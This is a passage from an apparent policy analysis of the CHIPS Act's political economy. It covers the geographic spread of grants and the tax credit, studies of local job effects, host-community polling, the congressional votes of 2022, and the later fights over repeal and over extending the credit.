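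If the program's managers had cared mainly about holding a coalition together, they could have finished these awards cheaply. The delay suggests that Commerce was not managing the program to spread money across the country, under either president. The delay may also mean that small companies lack the staff to push an application through, or the influence to complain when it stalls.

### The tax credit

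Under Section 48D of the Internal Revenue Code, a company gets a tax credit equal to 35% of its qualified investment in a plant that makes chips or chipmaking equipment, or 25% for property that entered service by the end of 2025. Companies don't compete for the credit, and no official decides which plants deserve it. A company that owes little tax can take the credit as a payment instead.

Congress did not cap the credit per project or in total. For a large fab, the credit is usually worth more than the award. If a company builds a $20 billion fab and $18 billion of the cost qualifies, the 35% credit is worth $6.3 billion. An award covering the median share of capital cost, 14.2%, would be worth about $2.8 billion.

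In 2022 the CHIPS Act's investment tax credit was officially estimated to cost about $24 billion, which implies $96 billion of qualifying investment at the original 25% rate. TSMC and Samsung alone planned to spend about $102 billion on the Arizona and Texas projects covered by their CHIPS awards. Some of that spending won't qualify, but many other companies are building too, so the estimate now looks far too low.

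The size of the underestimate depends on what companies actually build. If half of the $770 billion in announcements that LaRocca counted qualified, the credit would cost $96 billion at the old rate and $135 billion at the new one. These are rough calculations, not an official forecast, but even the lower figure is well over twice the $39 billion for CHIPS awards.

The credit is probably at least as concentrated as the awards, because it is proportional to investment and a few companies plan most of the new capacity. It also leaves out many suppliers, since firms that make gases or chemicals for fabs generally can't claim it.

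Under current law, a plant qualifies for the tax credit only if construction begins by December 31, 2026, a deadline that supporters in Congress have been trying to extend. Companies that have already broken ground keep the credit either way. An extension would most benefit companies planning their next fab, which are largely the same giants that already have the biggest awards.

### Thirty states or four

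The Semiconductor Industry Association counts 30 states with announced projects, up from 28. This is far more than the effective number of four, but the two figures measure different things.

| What is counted | States |
|---|---|
| Any announced chip investment since 2020 | 30 |
| A final CHIPS award by July 2026 | 23 |
| A final CHIPS award by July 2025 | 19 |
| At least $500 million in awards by July 2025 | 9 |
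| Effective number, by award money, July 2025 | 4.0 |

The association counts announced projects, whether or not the government is paying for them. It lists 160, more than three times as many as Commerce has funded. Some of the companies never had an award, and others have only the tax credit. Announced projects can also be scaled back or canceled. Borges and colleagues cited an earlier total of $540 billion and noted that the number was still changing.

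Small grants can also easily inflate a count of states. Brookings studied 13 federal programs that together gave $41 billion to particular places, four-fifths of it from the CHIPS Act. The money reached all 50 states, but ten labor markets received 78% of it. Much of the spread came from planning grants, typically between $100,000 and $1 million, which went to 123 labor markets.

Politicians have their own reasons to treat promised money as awarded. In 2025 the Democratic National Committee published a list of investments that states would lose if Trump got the CHIPS Act repealed. It included $800 million for North Carolina, although the state had no final award at the time. The figure probably reflects Wolfspeed's preliminary terms for up to $750 million, which NIST's *CHIPS Program Office Awards* shows as split between North Carolina and New York.

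Announced projects can matter to the coalition even without an award. A company that plans to claim the tax credit has a reason to defend it, and a governor who has promised a town a factory will not want to explain why it was never built. The map of announced projects is therefore a fair guide to who might defend the credit, but the list of awards is a better guide to who might defend the grants.

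The wider map covers thirty states, whose 60 senators are enough to end a filibuster, but it doesn't cover a majority of House districts. Even if each of the 160 announced projects were in a different district, they would fall 58 districts short. The actual number of districts is lower because the projects cluster tightly around Phoenix and Austin. The remaining votes would have to come from members whose districts have only a supplier or nothing.

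## What host communities gain and whether voters notice

Most House districts have no subsidized fab, so the political reach of the subsidies depends on how far the gains spread beyond the plants and whether residents connect those gains with a federal law. Jobs are the easiest gain to measure.

### Jobs in 149 counties

Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2025), in *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*, used quarterly payroll records for American counties from 2015 to early 2025. Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in places that a policy affected with the change in places that it didn't:

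effect = (change in chip counties) − (change in comparison counties)

If chip jobs rose by 130 in the average chip county and by 20 in the average comparison county, the estimated effect would be 110 jobs.

The three economists made two comparisons. The first set 149 counties that already had a chip facility against 752 that had other high-tech employers but no chip production. The second set 83 counties with a fab against 66 that had only other kinds of chip facility. Both use the equation

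Yᵢₜ = μ + αᵢ + γₜ + β(Treatedᵢ × Postₜ) + εᵢₜ

Here Y is the number of chip jobs in county i in quarter t, and μ is a constant. The α term accounts for lasting differences between counties, γ for changes that affected all of them at once, and ε for random variation. The main result is β, the number of extra jobs in chip counties after June 2021, when the Senate passed a forerunner of the CHIPS Act. In their preferred version, the economists also weighted the comparison counties so that their earlier employment trend matched the chip counties'.

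The estimated gain was 110 chip jobs per county in the first comparison and 180 in the second, an increase of about 12% in each. Multiplying by the number of counties gives 16,390 and 14,940 jobs nationally. In 2021, the Semiconductor Industry Association had forecast 42,000. Nonresidential building construction added another 136 jobs per county in the first comparison and 203 in the second.

Most residents would not notice gains of this size. The average chip county had about 307,000 total jobs, so 110 more is one extra job for every 2,800. The study found no reliable effect on total employment or county GDP. The estimate for total employment was slightly negative in the first comparison and a 2.2% gain in the second, significant only at the 10% level. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out small gains, since normal fluctuations in a county that large would hide a change of a few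 hundred jobs.

The main weakness of the method is that γ absorbs any effect common to all the counties. If the act had also created 50 jobs in each of the 901 counties in the first comparison, the study would have missed all of these jobs, about 45,000 in total. This matters for the argument about geographic spread because the method can't detect a small benefit that reached nearly everywhere. Erten and colleagues argue that such effects were probably small, since the program was tiny relative to the economy. National chip employment also rose by about 18,000 over the period, which is close to their totals.

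The economist Gabriel Chodorow-Reich raised a different problem in a comment published with the paper. The comparison counties had fewer than 3,000 chip jobs between them, so subtracting their change barely affects the estimate, which is basically the average rise in chip counties. That rise could have come from the global chip shortage. Chip employment in Germany followed a similar path once Chodorow-Reich removed jumps caused by reclassified factories. Erten and colleagues reply that the shortage was already acute in late 2020, months before American hiring rose sharply, and that chipmakers' shares jumped the day after the Senate bill was filed. The shortage and the legislation probably both contributed. The study also leaves out new plants in counties with no previous chip industry, which would make its totals too low.

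Nearly all the hiring took place before President Biden signed the act in August 2022. In July 2021, for example, the head of GlobalFoundries announced about 1,000 new jobs in Malta, New York, at a press conference with Senator Chuck Schumer and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. After the signing, national chip employment stayed flat until mid-2024, then fell sharply. Another commentator on the paper, Pinelopi Goldberg, pointed out that the gains had almost disappeared by February 2025. Anyone judging the act by chip jobs in November 2024 would have seen an industry laying people off.

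### Why Phoenix looks different

An average over 149 counties is a poor guide to the few places with giant projects. In *Where the CHIPS Fall*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Wu and Liu (2026) studied Maricopa County, Arizona, which contains Phoenix. TSMC and Intel had committed about $300 billion there. For each of 11 industries, Wu and Liu built a synthetic Maricopa, a weighted mix of counties whose employment had moved like Maricopa's before TSMC broke ground in April 2021. They then measured how far employment in the real county had diverged from the synthetic one by the end of 2025.

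| Extra jobs | Average of 149 chip counties | Average of 83 fab counties | Maricopa County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturing | 110 | 180 | No measurable change |
| Nonresidential building construction | 136 | 203 | 4,200 |

Installers of electrical, plumbing and cooling systems added another 5,500 jobs in Maricopa, and eight supplier industries added 7,100. The total averaged 16,800 jobs over the whole period and reached 26,500 in 2025, or about 1.5% of the county's earlier employment. More than 80% of the supplier jobs were in wholesale trade and technical services, because many specialized suppliers still make their products elsewhere and open only a local sales or engineering office. Some of the supplier estimates are uncertain. Gains were clear in four of the eight industries in a test that ranks Maricopa against the comparison counties, and in only one in a stricter test.

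The chip manufacturing number is the most surprising. TSMC had hired more than 3,000 people in Arizona by early 2025, but Intel was cutting its workforce there, and the study measures the net result.

Scale explains most of the difference between the two studies' results for construction. For chip jobs, the choice of comparison counties also matters. Erten and colleagues used comparison counties with hardly any chip workers, so their estimate counts the nationwide hiring surge of 2021 and 2022 as an effect of the act. Wu and Liu used comparison counties that had a chip industry, so the surge occurred in both groups and canceled out. Their data also run to the end of 2025, by which time the industry had been shrinking for more than a year.

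Wu and Liu put the federal cost at about $550,000 per job in grants alone, and close to $1 million with tax credits. Earlier studies of stimulus spending found $22,000 to $125,000 per job. Wu and Liu's grant figure, $14.5 billion, seems to include Intel's entire award, though part of that money is for other states. Arizona's grants come to $10.8 billion at most, or roughly $400,000 per job. That is still expensive, but the cost per job should fall as more fabs open, and creating jobs was not the main purpose of the act.

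The mix of jobs may matter more politically than the cost. Construction workers are the largest group of beneficiaries so far, and they will move to other sites when the building stops. That could take many years in Arizona, where so much is left to build, but it will happen much sooner in a town with a single fab.

### What the neighbors object to

A big plant also brings costs, mostly for people who already live nearby. Consumer prices in Maricopa rose about 5 percentage points more than in the synthetic county, and house prices about 4 points more. Wu and Liu caution that the fabs may not be the only cause.

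Micron plans a complex of four memory fabs in Clay, New York, just north of Syracuse. The company had hoped to start building in 2024, but a long environmental review helped delay groundbreaking until January 2026, and Micron expected to produce its first chips there around 2030. *Be a Good Neighbor, Micron* (Smith, 2026) reports that the project will permanently destroy nearly 300 of the site's roughly 422 acres of wetlands. The finished complex would use more electricity than all customers in the Central New York grid zone used in 2023, and would take 48 million gallons of water a day from Lake Ontario. Smith works for Jobs to Move America, a group that wants Micron to sign a binding agreement on jobs and the environment, so the report focuses on the project's drawbacks. Still, local people have good reason to worry about pollution after years of cleaning up industrial waste in nearby Onondaga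 Lake.

Opponents in Peoria, Arizona, got a chip-packaging plant moved. Amkor, which has a CHIPS award, had chosen a site near the Vistancia housing development, where residents objected to the location, citing the building's height, its water use and the traffic. In 2025 the city approved a larger site elsewhere in Peoria, and Amkor expanded its plans.

Most people near these plants want them. *Large majority of Arizonans support desalination plant, according to poll* (Kittilson, 2022) reports an October 2022 poll in which 80% of likely Arizona voters supported TSMC's fab. A business chamber runs the outlet that reported this poll, but a poll commissioned by Micron's critics found similar support in New York. Data for Progress (2026) surveyed 624 registered voters in Onondaga County, which includes Clay, and found 70% in favor of the Micron complex and 24% against. While 87% expected it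 to be good for jobs, 60% expected it to be bad for the environment. About 80% were worried about the power supply, although the pollster asked about each worry by name, which tends to produce high numbers. The poll also found that 87% thought the law should require Micron to make certain local investments.

These voters want to bargain with Micron over its terms, so their representatives can defend the plant while criticizing the company. Supporting the plant doesn't commit them to supporting whatever else Micron wants from government.

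### Who has heard of the CHIPS Act

Few Americans know much about the CHIPS Act. *The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 Ten Months In* (Kleinberg 2023) found that about a quarter of respondents had heard "some" or "a great deal" about it, including 35% of men and 15% of women. Awareness was still low just before the 2024 election. In YouGov's *Economic Legislation* (2024), a survey of 1,106 adults that October, 62% had heard nothing about the act and only 10% had heard a lot. Just 30% had heard nothing about the Inflation Reduction Act, the clean-energy and health law that Biden signed a week after the CHIPS Act.

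YouGov's regional results show no sign that the big projects made the law well known. In the West, which includes Arizona, Idaho and Oregon, 66% had heard nothing about it, slightly more than in the country as a whole. This is a crude test because the West also includes California. Opinions followed party lines, with 36% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans saying the act had helped the economy. The most common answer overall was "not sure".

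In a Data for Progress poll of Onondaga County, 81% of respondents had heard some or a lot about Micron's plans, and 59% had heard that much about the more than $20 billion in federal, state and local money behind them. The pollster didn't ask which government had paid what. It did ask about several politicians, including Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat who had backed the plant with a large state subsidy, and County Executive Ryan McMahon, a Republican who had helped recruit Micron.

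| Onondaga County voters | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the Micron complex | 71% | 68% | 73% |
| Favorable view of Hochul | 75% | 36% | 10% |
| Favorable view of McMahon | 48% | 42% | 49% |

Republicans liked the plant as much as Democrats did, but they did not like Governor Hochul, who helped pay for it. She might have been even less popular without Micron, and McMahon's similar support from both parties could have other causes, so the poll can't show how much credit either of them got for the plant.

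These results fit Douglas Arnold's theory well. It holds that voters must notice an effect, trace it to government and then find a politician to reward. Voters easily notice a fab, but fewer know of government's role in it, and most seem to fall back on their party when deciding which politician to credit.

### Do subsidized factories move votes?

No published study seems to isolate the effect of chip plants on elections. The closest is *Industrial Policy Projects Boosted Harris and Hurt Trump*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. It pools chip projects with infrastructure and clean energy projects, and compares each county's vote in 2020 and 2024 with the number of projects announced there, controlling for earlier elections, education, unemployment and other local conditions. Each project was associated with a gain of 0.028 percentage points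 for Kamala Harris relative to Biden's 2020 result.

The median county had four projects, together worth about 0.11 percentage points, or 110 votes out of 100,000. Factories had a slightly smaller effect than roads and other infrastructure, and in a second dataset their effect was not statistically significant. The study counts projects, so a $20 billion fab counts the same as a small grant, which makes it a poor guide to places like Clay or north Phoenix. It also includes projects where work had not started.

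Studies of clean-energy factories are closer to the case of a single large plant, and they find even less effect on voting. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Breaking Down or Charging Up*, the political scientists Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd compared counties that gained such factories under Biden with similar counties that did not. They tried three statistical models on three samples, and every estimate of the effect on Harris's vote was close to zero. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026) also covered elections for Congress and governor, and found no consistent reward or punishment. *Big Investments, No Electoral Reward* found that low-carbon investments brought no reward in the presidential vote.

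Bergquist and Shepherd also interviewed local leaders and workers around two Ford battery plants, in Calhoun County, Michigan, and Hardin County, Kentucky. The plants were projected to bring many jobs relative to the local population, one for every 22 residents in the Kentucky case. People welcomed the jobs but mostly credited the state, which had found the land and offered incentives. The Republican members of Congress who represented the two areas did not correct them, and several attacked federal support for electric vehicles. Leaders of the construction and electrical unions were the main exceptions. They understood the federal role well but had trouble convincing their own members that a new administration would undo it.

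The timing of costs and benefits also worked against the plants, because neighbors who disliked the project already lived nearby and most of the future workers did not. In Marshall, Michigan, three critics of the Ford plant ran for the township board in August 2024 and beat the incumbents by wide margins.

These interviews also suggest that host communities may not defend demand for what their plants make. Congress was withdrawing tax credits for electric car buyers, which threatened battery sales. One union leader thought this endangered the industry's survival, but most local leaders thought their plant was safe because Ford had already spent so much. In December 2025 Ford announced that it would shift both plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many of the Kentucky workers. If most leaders near a battery plant saw no threat in a policy aimed directly at electric car buyers, people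 near a fab may well overlook a cap on AI computing.

Government spending can win some votes. The Center for American Progress cites a study by Steven Levitt and James Snyder, who found that in the 1980s an extra $100 of federal spending per person raised an incumbent's vote share by 0.42 percentage points. But the effect may depend on which party an area already favors. Brookings' *Do politicians get rewarded for spending money* describes research by Katherine Einstein, Kris-Stella Trump and a coauthor, who found that the 2009 stimulus made Republican areas more Republican and Democratic areas more Democratic. If fab subsidies work the same way, a Democratic president would gain little from subsidizing a fab in a Republican district, although the district's representative might still benefit.

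### Acting on credit that may never come

Politicians could defend fabs even if voters never reward them, because they can't know that in advance. A politician who expects a close race fears losing a few hundred votes, and attending a ribbon-cutting takes little effort. Democrats were counting on chip investments to help them in 2024, according to Axios' *Democrats work to own CHIPS on campaign trail* (2024), even though one of their pollsters warned that many Americans had never heard of the program.

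Justin Grimmer, Solomon Messing and Sean Westwood found some evidence that voters respond more to the number of messages they get about local spending than to the amounts involved. A senator can therefore benefit almost as much from announcing a $20 million award as a $2 billion one, which makes the small CHIPS awards politically useful out of proportion to their share of the money.

A politician can claim credit for a plant without having voted for the subsidy. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas voted against the CHIPS Act in 2022. Axios' *CHIPS ads in the 2024 election* (2024) reported that he later ran advertisements about speeding up permits for new Texas chip plants. He won that year. Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who had supported the act, advertised the jobs that Intel's plant would bring and lost. Two races can't show whether the advertisements affected the results, but Cruz's campaign shows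 why expected credit is a weak reason to vote for the subsidy.

Fear of blame probably motivates legislators more than hope of credit. A legislator who votes to cancel a half-built fab gives an opponent a simple story to tell and a building site to film it at, and blame is harder to share with rivals than credit. In 2024, House Speaker Mike Johnson talked about repealing the act while appearing near Syracuse with a Republican congressman who was fighting to keep his seat. Johnson backed away from the remark within hours.

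## How Congress passed the CHIPS Act and has defended it

The CHIPS Act began as a security request. Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who led the House China Task Force in 2020, told The Texas Tribune that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross approached him that year. They wanted help to start making security-critical goods in the United States and to move supply chains out of Taiwan.

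In June 2020 McCaul and Senator John Cornyn, another Texas Republican, introduced the CHIPS for America Act with two Democrats, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia and Representative Doris Matsui of California. In its announcement, Cornyn's office promised American jobs and national security. Congress attached the bill to the annual defense act, which became law in January 2021 after Congress overrode a veto unrelated to chips. The law set up the grant program but gave it no money.

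Congress took another year and a half to provide the money. Supporters put the funding into a package of bills meant to confront China, The Japan Times (2021) reported, and President Biden asked for as much as $50 billion. The Senate passed its package in June 2021 by 68 to 32, with 19 Republicans in favor, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Seeking to counter China on chips, Congress gets stuck fighting itself*. The House passed a different package, and negotiators couldn't reconcile the two. In July 2022 congressional leaders settled for a narrower bill, the $280 billion CHIPS and Science Act, most of which was for research.

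### The votes of July 2022

Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, had threatened to block even the narrower bill if Democrats went ahead with a separate climate and tax bill. They planned to pass that bill through reconciliation, a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster and so needs no Republican votes. In mid-July, Senator Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, seemed to kill the climate bill by refusing to support it, and the threat lapsed.

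The Senate passed the chip bill on July 27. Hours later, Manchin and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, announced that they had agreed on $369 billion for energy and climate programs after all. House Republican leaders, who had not planned to tell their members how to vote on the bill, told them that night to vote no. The Hill's *House passes chips and science bill, sending measure to Biden’s desk* reported that the House passed it the next day.

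| | Democrats and allied independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, July 27 (64–33) | 47 yes, 1 no | 17 yes, 32 no |
| House, July 28 (243–187) | 219 yes, 1 present | 24 yes, 187 no |

Party strongly predicted how House members voted. No Democrat voted against the bill, and only 11% of Republicans voted for it.

The bill needed Republican votes only in the Senate, where the 47 Democratic votes were 13 short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. Democrats could pass it alone in the House, as Representative Dave Joyce, an Ohio Republican who voted yes, pointed out in The Hill's *Why two dozen in House GOP supported CHIPS despite last-minute whip*. A House Republican from a host district could vote no, stay on good terms with the party and still expect the plant to get its money, so the House no votes are weaker evidence than they seem that local interests didn't influence members.

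### Did host districts predict support?

There seems to be no published study of the CHIPS roll-call votes. CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?* is the closest, but it is about solar tariffs. The names of the 24 House Republicans who voted for the act are public, so readers can easily compare their districts with the places that later got the money.

| State | Share of CHIPS awards by July 2025 | House Republicans in July 2022 | Voted yes |
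|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 44% | 4 | 0 |
| Texas | 17% | 24 | 2 |
| New York | 14% | 7 | 2 |
| Idaho | 7% | 2 | 0 |
| Oregon | 5% | 1 | 0 |
| Ohio | 4% | 12 | 8 |
| Indiana | 3% | 7 | 2 |
| Utah | 2% | 4 | 0 |
| New Mexico | 1% | 1 | 0 |
| All other states | 3% | 149 | 10 |

House Republicans' votes give the local explanation only weak support. In the nine states with the most money, 14 of 62 House Republicans voted yes, or 23%, against 7% elsewhere, but Ohio accounts for most of that difference. In the other eight states the figure was 12%, and with so few yes votes the remaining gap could easily be chance. Arizona, Idaho, Oregon, Utah and New Mexico went on to receive about 60% of the money, and none of their 12 House Republicans voted for the bill.

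Eight places that later got large awards had a Republican representative when the House voted on the CHIPS Act. The members for New Albany, Ohio (Intel), Clay, New York (Micron), and West Lafayette, Indiana (SK Hynix) voted for it. The members for north Phoenix (TSMC), Taylor, Texas (Samsung), Sherman, Texas (Texas Instruments), Boise (Micron), and Lehi, Utah (Texas Instruments) voted against it.

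Three of the eight representatives voted yes, a share well above 11%, but Micron and SK Hynix announced the plants in Clay and West Lafayette only after the vote. Companies had already made their plans public in north Phoenix, Taylor, Sherman and New Albany, and of those four places' representatives, only New Albany's voted yes.

Ohio may have been different because its plant was visibly at risk. Intel had announced the New Albany project in January 2022, but in June it postponed the groundbreaking ceremony because Congress had not yet funded the act. TSMC, by contrast, had been building in Phoenix for over a year. If so, a planned fab influences a vote mainly when the company can credibly threaten to delay it or build elsewhere. In explaining his yes vote, Joyce cited national security first and then the investments coming to Ohio.

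John Katko, who represented Clay, New York, and was hoping for a plant, told the House that the bill could bring "transformational investments" to his district. Micron chose the district about ten weeks later, but Katko was retiring, so the news could not help him win reelection. By the time of the vote, eight of the other 23 Republicans who voted yes had also decided not to run again or had lost a primary. Departing members have less to fear from party leaders and little use for credit from voters. The desire for reelection therefore does not easily explain these nine votes, which were more than a third of the Republican votes for the bill.

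David Schweikert of Arizona is the clearest counterexample. He voted against the act even though he held a swing seat, where local jobs should count for more. His district benefited directly from the state's chip boom, according to Axios' *Republicans show little appetite to repeal CHIPS Act*.

In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott and the Republican speaker of the state house backed the bill and talked about the jobs it could bring. Samsung had recently filed paperwork suggesting it might build 11 more fabs in the state over two decades. But only two Texas Republicans in the U.S. House, McCaul and Kay Granger of Fort Worth, voted for the bill, according to The Texas Tribune. State officials have to compete for factories and explain to voters why they won or lost them, while a member of Congress in a safe seat probably worries more about the next primary.

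Local manufacturers' dependence on chips didn't change votes either. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution noted that the chip shortage had at times shut down the Kia car plant in West Point, Georgia, but no Georgia Republican supported the bill.

The Senate vote is the strongest evidence against the idea that spreading plants across states built the majority. Of the 17 Republican senators who voted yes, 12 came from states that still had no CHIPS award in July 2025, including Kentucky, Louisiana, Maine, Mississippi and Nebraska. The other five, added to the 47 Democrats, would have made only 52 votes. Some of the 12 may have hoped for plants that never got an award. North Carolina, whose two Republican senators both voted yes, is home to the chipmaker Wolfspeed. But such hopes are unlikely to explain all 12 votes. The simplest alternative is that many of these senators wanted the factories in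 the United States and did not much mind where.

### China, Taiwan and the factory back home

Most Republican supporters said at the time that they backed the bill for national security. McCaul told reporters that an invasion of Taiwan would give China control of the world's chip market. Tom Cole of Oklahoma, a state with no major fab at stake, called the bill a step toward keeping "Communist China at bay". Democrats from fab states also cited security. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, where Intel and TSMC were both building, said he worried more about chips for fighter aircraft and missiles than for vacuum cleaners.

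Statements like these can't settle the matter, because a politician who wants a factory has good reason to call it a security measure. Senator John Cornyn has given both explanations in one speech. In *Cornyn Hails CHIPS Successes, Texas Semiconductor Boom* (Office of Senator John Cornyn, 2026), he credits Pompeo and Ross with warning about foreign dependence, then says that the investment in Texas was "most important to me". In an opinion article the following month, *CHIPS Act will help America win the AI race with China* (Cornyn, 2026), he again starts with China and turns to the Texas plants near the end, but doesn't say which mattered more.

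Some China hawks opposed the bill. Representative Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin, one of the most prominent in the House, voted no along with every other Wisconsin Republican. He wanted a bill "laser-focused" on the Chinese Communist Party, Seehafer News reported. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas urged House Republicans to vote no even if they supported the bill, to punish Democrats for the climate deal. Far more than 24 House Republicans would have voted yes if fear of China had been enough to win their votes.

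The Democrats' climate deal was the only new fact between July 27 and July 28, which makes the change overnight the closest thing to an experiment in the bill's history. The bill's text, the threat to Taiwan and the location of every plant stayed the same. Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the senior Republican on the House science committee, had worked on the research provisions and had been ready to support the bill. He voted no and told the House that the deal had "changed the calculus". Dan Newhouse of Washington and Nicole Malliotakis of New York also said that the deal had influenced their votes.

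Estimates differ on how many Republican votes the bill lost because of the deal. Before the leaders stepped in, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania had predicted at least 30 Republican yes votes. In the end 24 Republicans voted yes, so by his prediction the bill lost at least six. Katko thought the leaders' instruction had made little difference. *24 House Republicans break with leadership, vote with Democrats* (Murray, Siegel and colleagues, 2022) reported that many House Republicans had still supported the bill the day before, which suggests a larger loss.

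National security concerns probably explain why the bill existed and why it passed the Senate. Local plants help explain who wrote it, and perhaps why it drew support from Ohio. But once the bill became part of a partisan fight, neither motive kept most House Republicans behind it. This kind of coalition is reliable on issues that attract little attention, but much less so on partisan ones.

Republicans became friendlier to the program once the money began to flow, including some who had voted against it. In September 2024 the House voted on a bill to exempt certain subsidized chip projects from federal environmental review. Kelly had introduced the bill in the Senate, and Ted Cruz of Texas, who had voted against the CHIPS Act, helped lead the effort. The bill passed by 257 to 125, according to Congress Docket's *On Motion to Suspend the Rules and Pass* (2024), two votes more than the two-thirds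 majority that the fast-track procedure required. It cost the Treasury almost nothing, so it was easier to support than another round of grants would have been.

### Two calls for repeal

Katko's successor in the Syracuse district was Brandon Williams, a Republican who supported the CHIPS Act but took office too late to vote on it. On November 1, 2024, four days before the election, House Speaker Mike Johnson came to campaign for him. Donald Trump had disparaged the law a week earlier, and a reporter asked Johnson whether Republicans would try to repeal it. Johnson, who had voted against the act, said they "probably will".

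By the end of the day, Johnson said in a statement that repeal was not on the agenda and that Congress might instead "streamline" the act by removing regulations and environmental requirements. Williams said Johnson had apologized to him privately and claimed to have misheard the question (Groves, 2024, *House Speaker Johnson walks back comment on repealing CHIPS Act*). Governor Hochul meanwhile accused anyone who wanted repeal of threatening 50,000 jobs in upstate New York. Williams lost the seat, but Johnson's remark may not have mattered, because New York had redrawn the district to make it more Democratic.

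This episode fits the theory of local defenders very closely. The plant was large, everyone in the district knew about it, and the threat came from a named person standing next to the local congressman in the last week of a close race. Few districts in the country met all of these conditions. Johnson might not have had to take back what he said if he had been campaigning in Florida.

The timing also mattered because Commerce had finalized only one award by then, so a new Congress could in principle have canceled nearly all of the grants.

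Trump himself called for repeal on March 4, 2025, in a speech to both houses of Congress. He called the act "a horrible, horrible thing" and told Johnson to use whatever money was left to reduce the national debt. Republicans had gone along with most of what Trump wanted that winter, including some controversial cabinet nominees, but not with this. McCaul said the president had gone off script and was not well informed. Cornyn thought repeal unlikely. Senator Todd Young of Indiana, one of the law's main authors, said he looked forward to improving it. Cole, who by then chaired the committee that controls federal spending, said he hadn't heard the remark, although his office confirmed he had attended the speech.

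Rich Gold, who represented Intel, told NOTUS for *No One Is Jumping to Meet Trump's Call to Repeal the CHIPS* that lobbyists had also checked in with the law's longstanding supporters to remind them how they had voted. The Semiconductor Industry Association declined to comment publicly. Arizona's two swing-district Republicans, Schweikert and Juan Ciscomani, did not answer Axios' questions. Three weeks after the speech, Johnson had not moved to hold a repeal vote, and none followed.

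There was little left to repeal, so this does not prove that the coalition can stop a president. By then Commerce had put most of the grant money under contract, and the government could not cancel the contracts without cause. Intel and TSMC had each already received more than $1 billion. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina pointed out that the government had already allocated most of the $52 billion. He was more worried about the tax credit, and warned that ending it suddenly would send companies to other countries. A vote for repeal would have angered host communities and saved little money, so members had good reason to avoid one even if they did not care about the program.

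Republican defenders also changed their account of the law's origins. Days after Trump's inauguration, McCaul and Cornyn published an article urging their party to "reclaim rightful credit" for the law, arguing that it had begun with Trump's cabinet. This gave Republicans a way to support the program without defending Biden. Trump kept the program but changed its terms, most visibly by having the government take a stake in Intel.

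### A larger credit with the same deadline

In July 2025, four months after calling the CHIPS Act horrible, Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It raised the CHIPS Act's largest subsidy, the Section 48D tax credit, from 25% to 35%, and cut tax credits for clean energy.

The increase in the chip credit is better evidence of support than the absence of a repeal vote, because no contract obliged Congress to raise it and the Republicans who controlled both chambers could have left it alone. It is weak evidence of bipartisan support, though. The law passed through reconciliation without any Democratic votes, and the credit was a small part of an enormous bill, so no member had to vote on it separately. Schweikert voted for the bill although he had opposed the CHIPS Act, while Tillis and Fitzpatrick, who had supported the act, voted against the bill for reasons unrelated to chips.

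A tax credit also suits Republicans better than a grant. In 2022 Cruz supported using the tax code to attract chipmakers but opposed giving billions directly to large corporations, which he said would invite corruption. Mike Crapo of Idaho, Micron's home state, made the same distinction. In 2021 he introduced the bill on which the credit is based, together with Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, where Intel has its largest operations. The next year he voted against the CHIPS Act, which contained a version of that credit along with the grants and the research money. By 2025 Crapo chaired the Senate Finance Committee, which wrote the Senate's tax provisions. Fab subsidies therefore have at least two overlapping coalitions, and the one for the credit includes conservatives who never supported the grants.

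However, Congress did not extend the December 31, 2026, deadline for starting construction. The BASIC Act, another 2025 bill, would have set the rate at 35% and extended the credit, but Congress adopted only the 35% rate. Cost is one likely reason, since official cost estimates are much lower for a credit that is about to expire than for one that runs into the 2030s.

### The fight over an extension

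Several bills would extend or widen the credit. The SEMI Investment Act would open it to suppliers of the materials that go into chips. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Tillis introduced it in the Senate in May 2025 with two Democrats, Michael Bennet of Colorado and Chris Coons of Delaware (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Bennet, Tillis, Coons Introduce Bill to Bolster Domestic Semiconductor Supply Chains*, 2025). The House version followed that November and would also extend the credit through 2031, according to SEMI (2025), the trade association for the chip supply chain.

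None of those four senators represents a state with a giant fab, and Blackburn had voted against the CHIPS Act. According to the theory, a narrow program should grow this way, by bringing in suppliers and so giving members from more places a reason to care. The wider coalition had not passed the bill by late 2026. A third proposal, the Semiconductor Superiority Act, would clarify that the credit covers chips made in space. Leddy's *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion* lists both as bipartisan bills with versions in each chamber.

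The industry began to push harder in May 2026, when the Semiconductor Industry Association and 17 other business groups wrote to congressional leaders asking them to extend the tax credit and expand it to cover chip design. The signatories represented carmakers, defense contractors, medical device companies and the AI and cloud computing industries, according to the association's *Top Business Groups Urge Congress to Extend, Expand Successful Semiconductor Tax Credit* (2026). SEMI (2026) and 23 of its member companies sent a separate letter the same day.

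The breadth of the first letter matters because companies that buy AI chips joined the companies that make them in asking for a subsidy, which would make the buyers' supplies cheaper or more secure. The request was easy for all of them to make, so it is little evidence of whether the chipmakers would support the buyers if Congress tried to limit AI computing.

The groups also told Congress that worldwide chip demand could exceed $1.6 trillion by 2027. The industry takes this to mean that the United States must compete for a growing number of plants, but companies with that much demand may not need a 35% tax credit to build. In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) makes a similar argument, calling the credit a subsidy for data centers that should expire on schedule.

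In July SEMI took executives to meet members of the House and Senate tax committees. The group argued that choosing a site, getting permits and arranging finance takes years, so a company only starting to plan could not meet the deadline. They also named South Korea, Taiwan and Japan as rivals with generous incentives. SEMI (2026) put South Korea's investment incentives at 20% to 30%.

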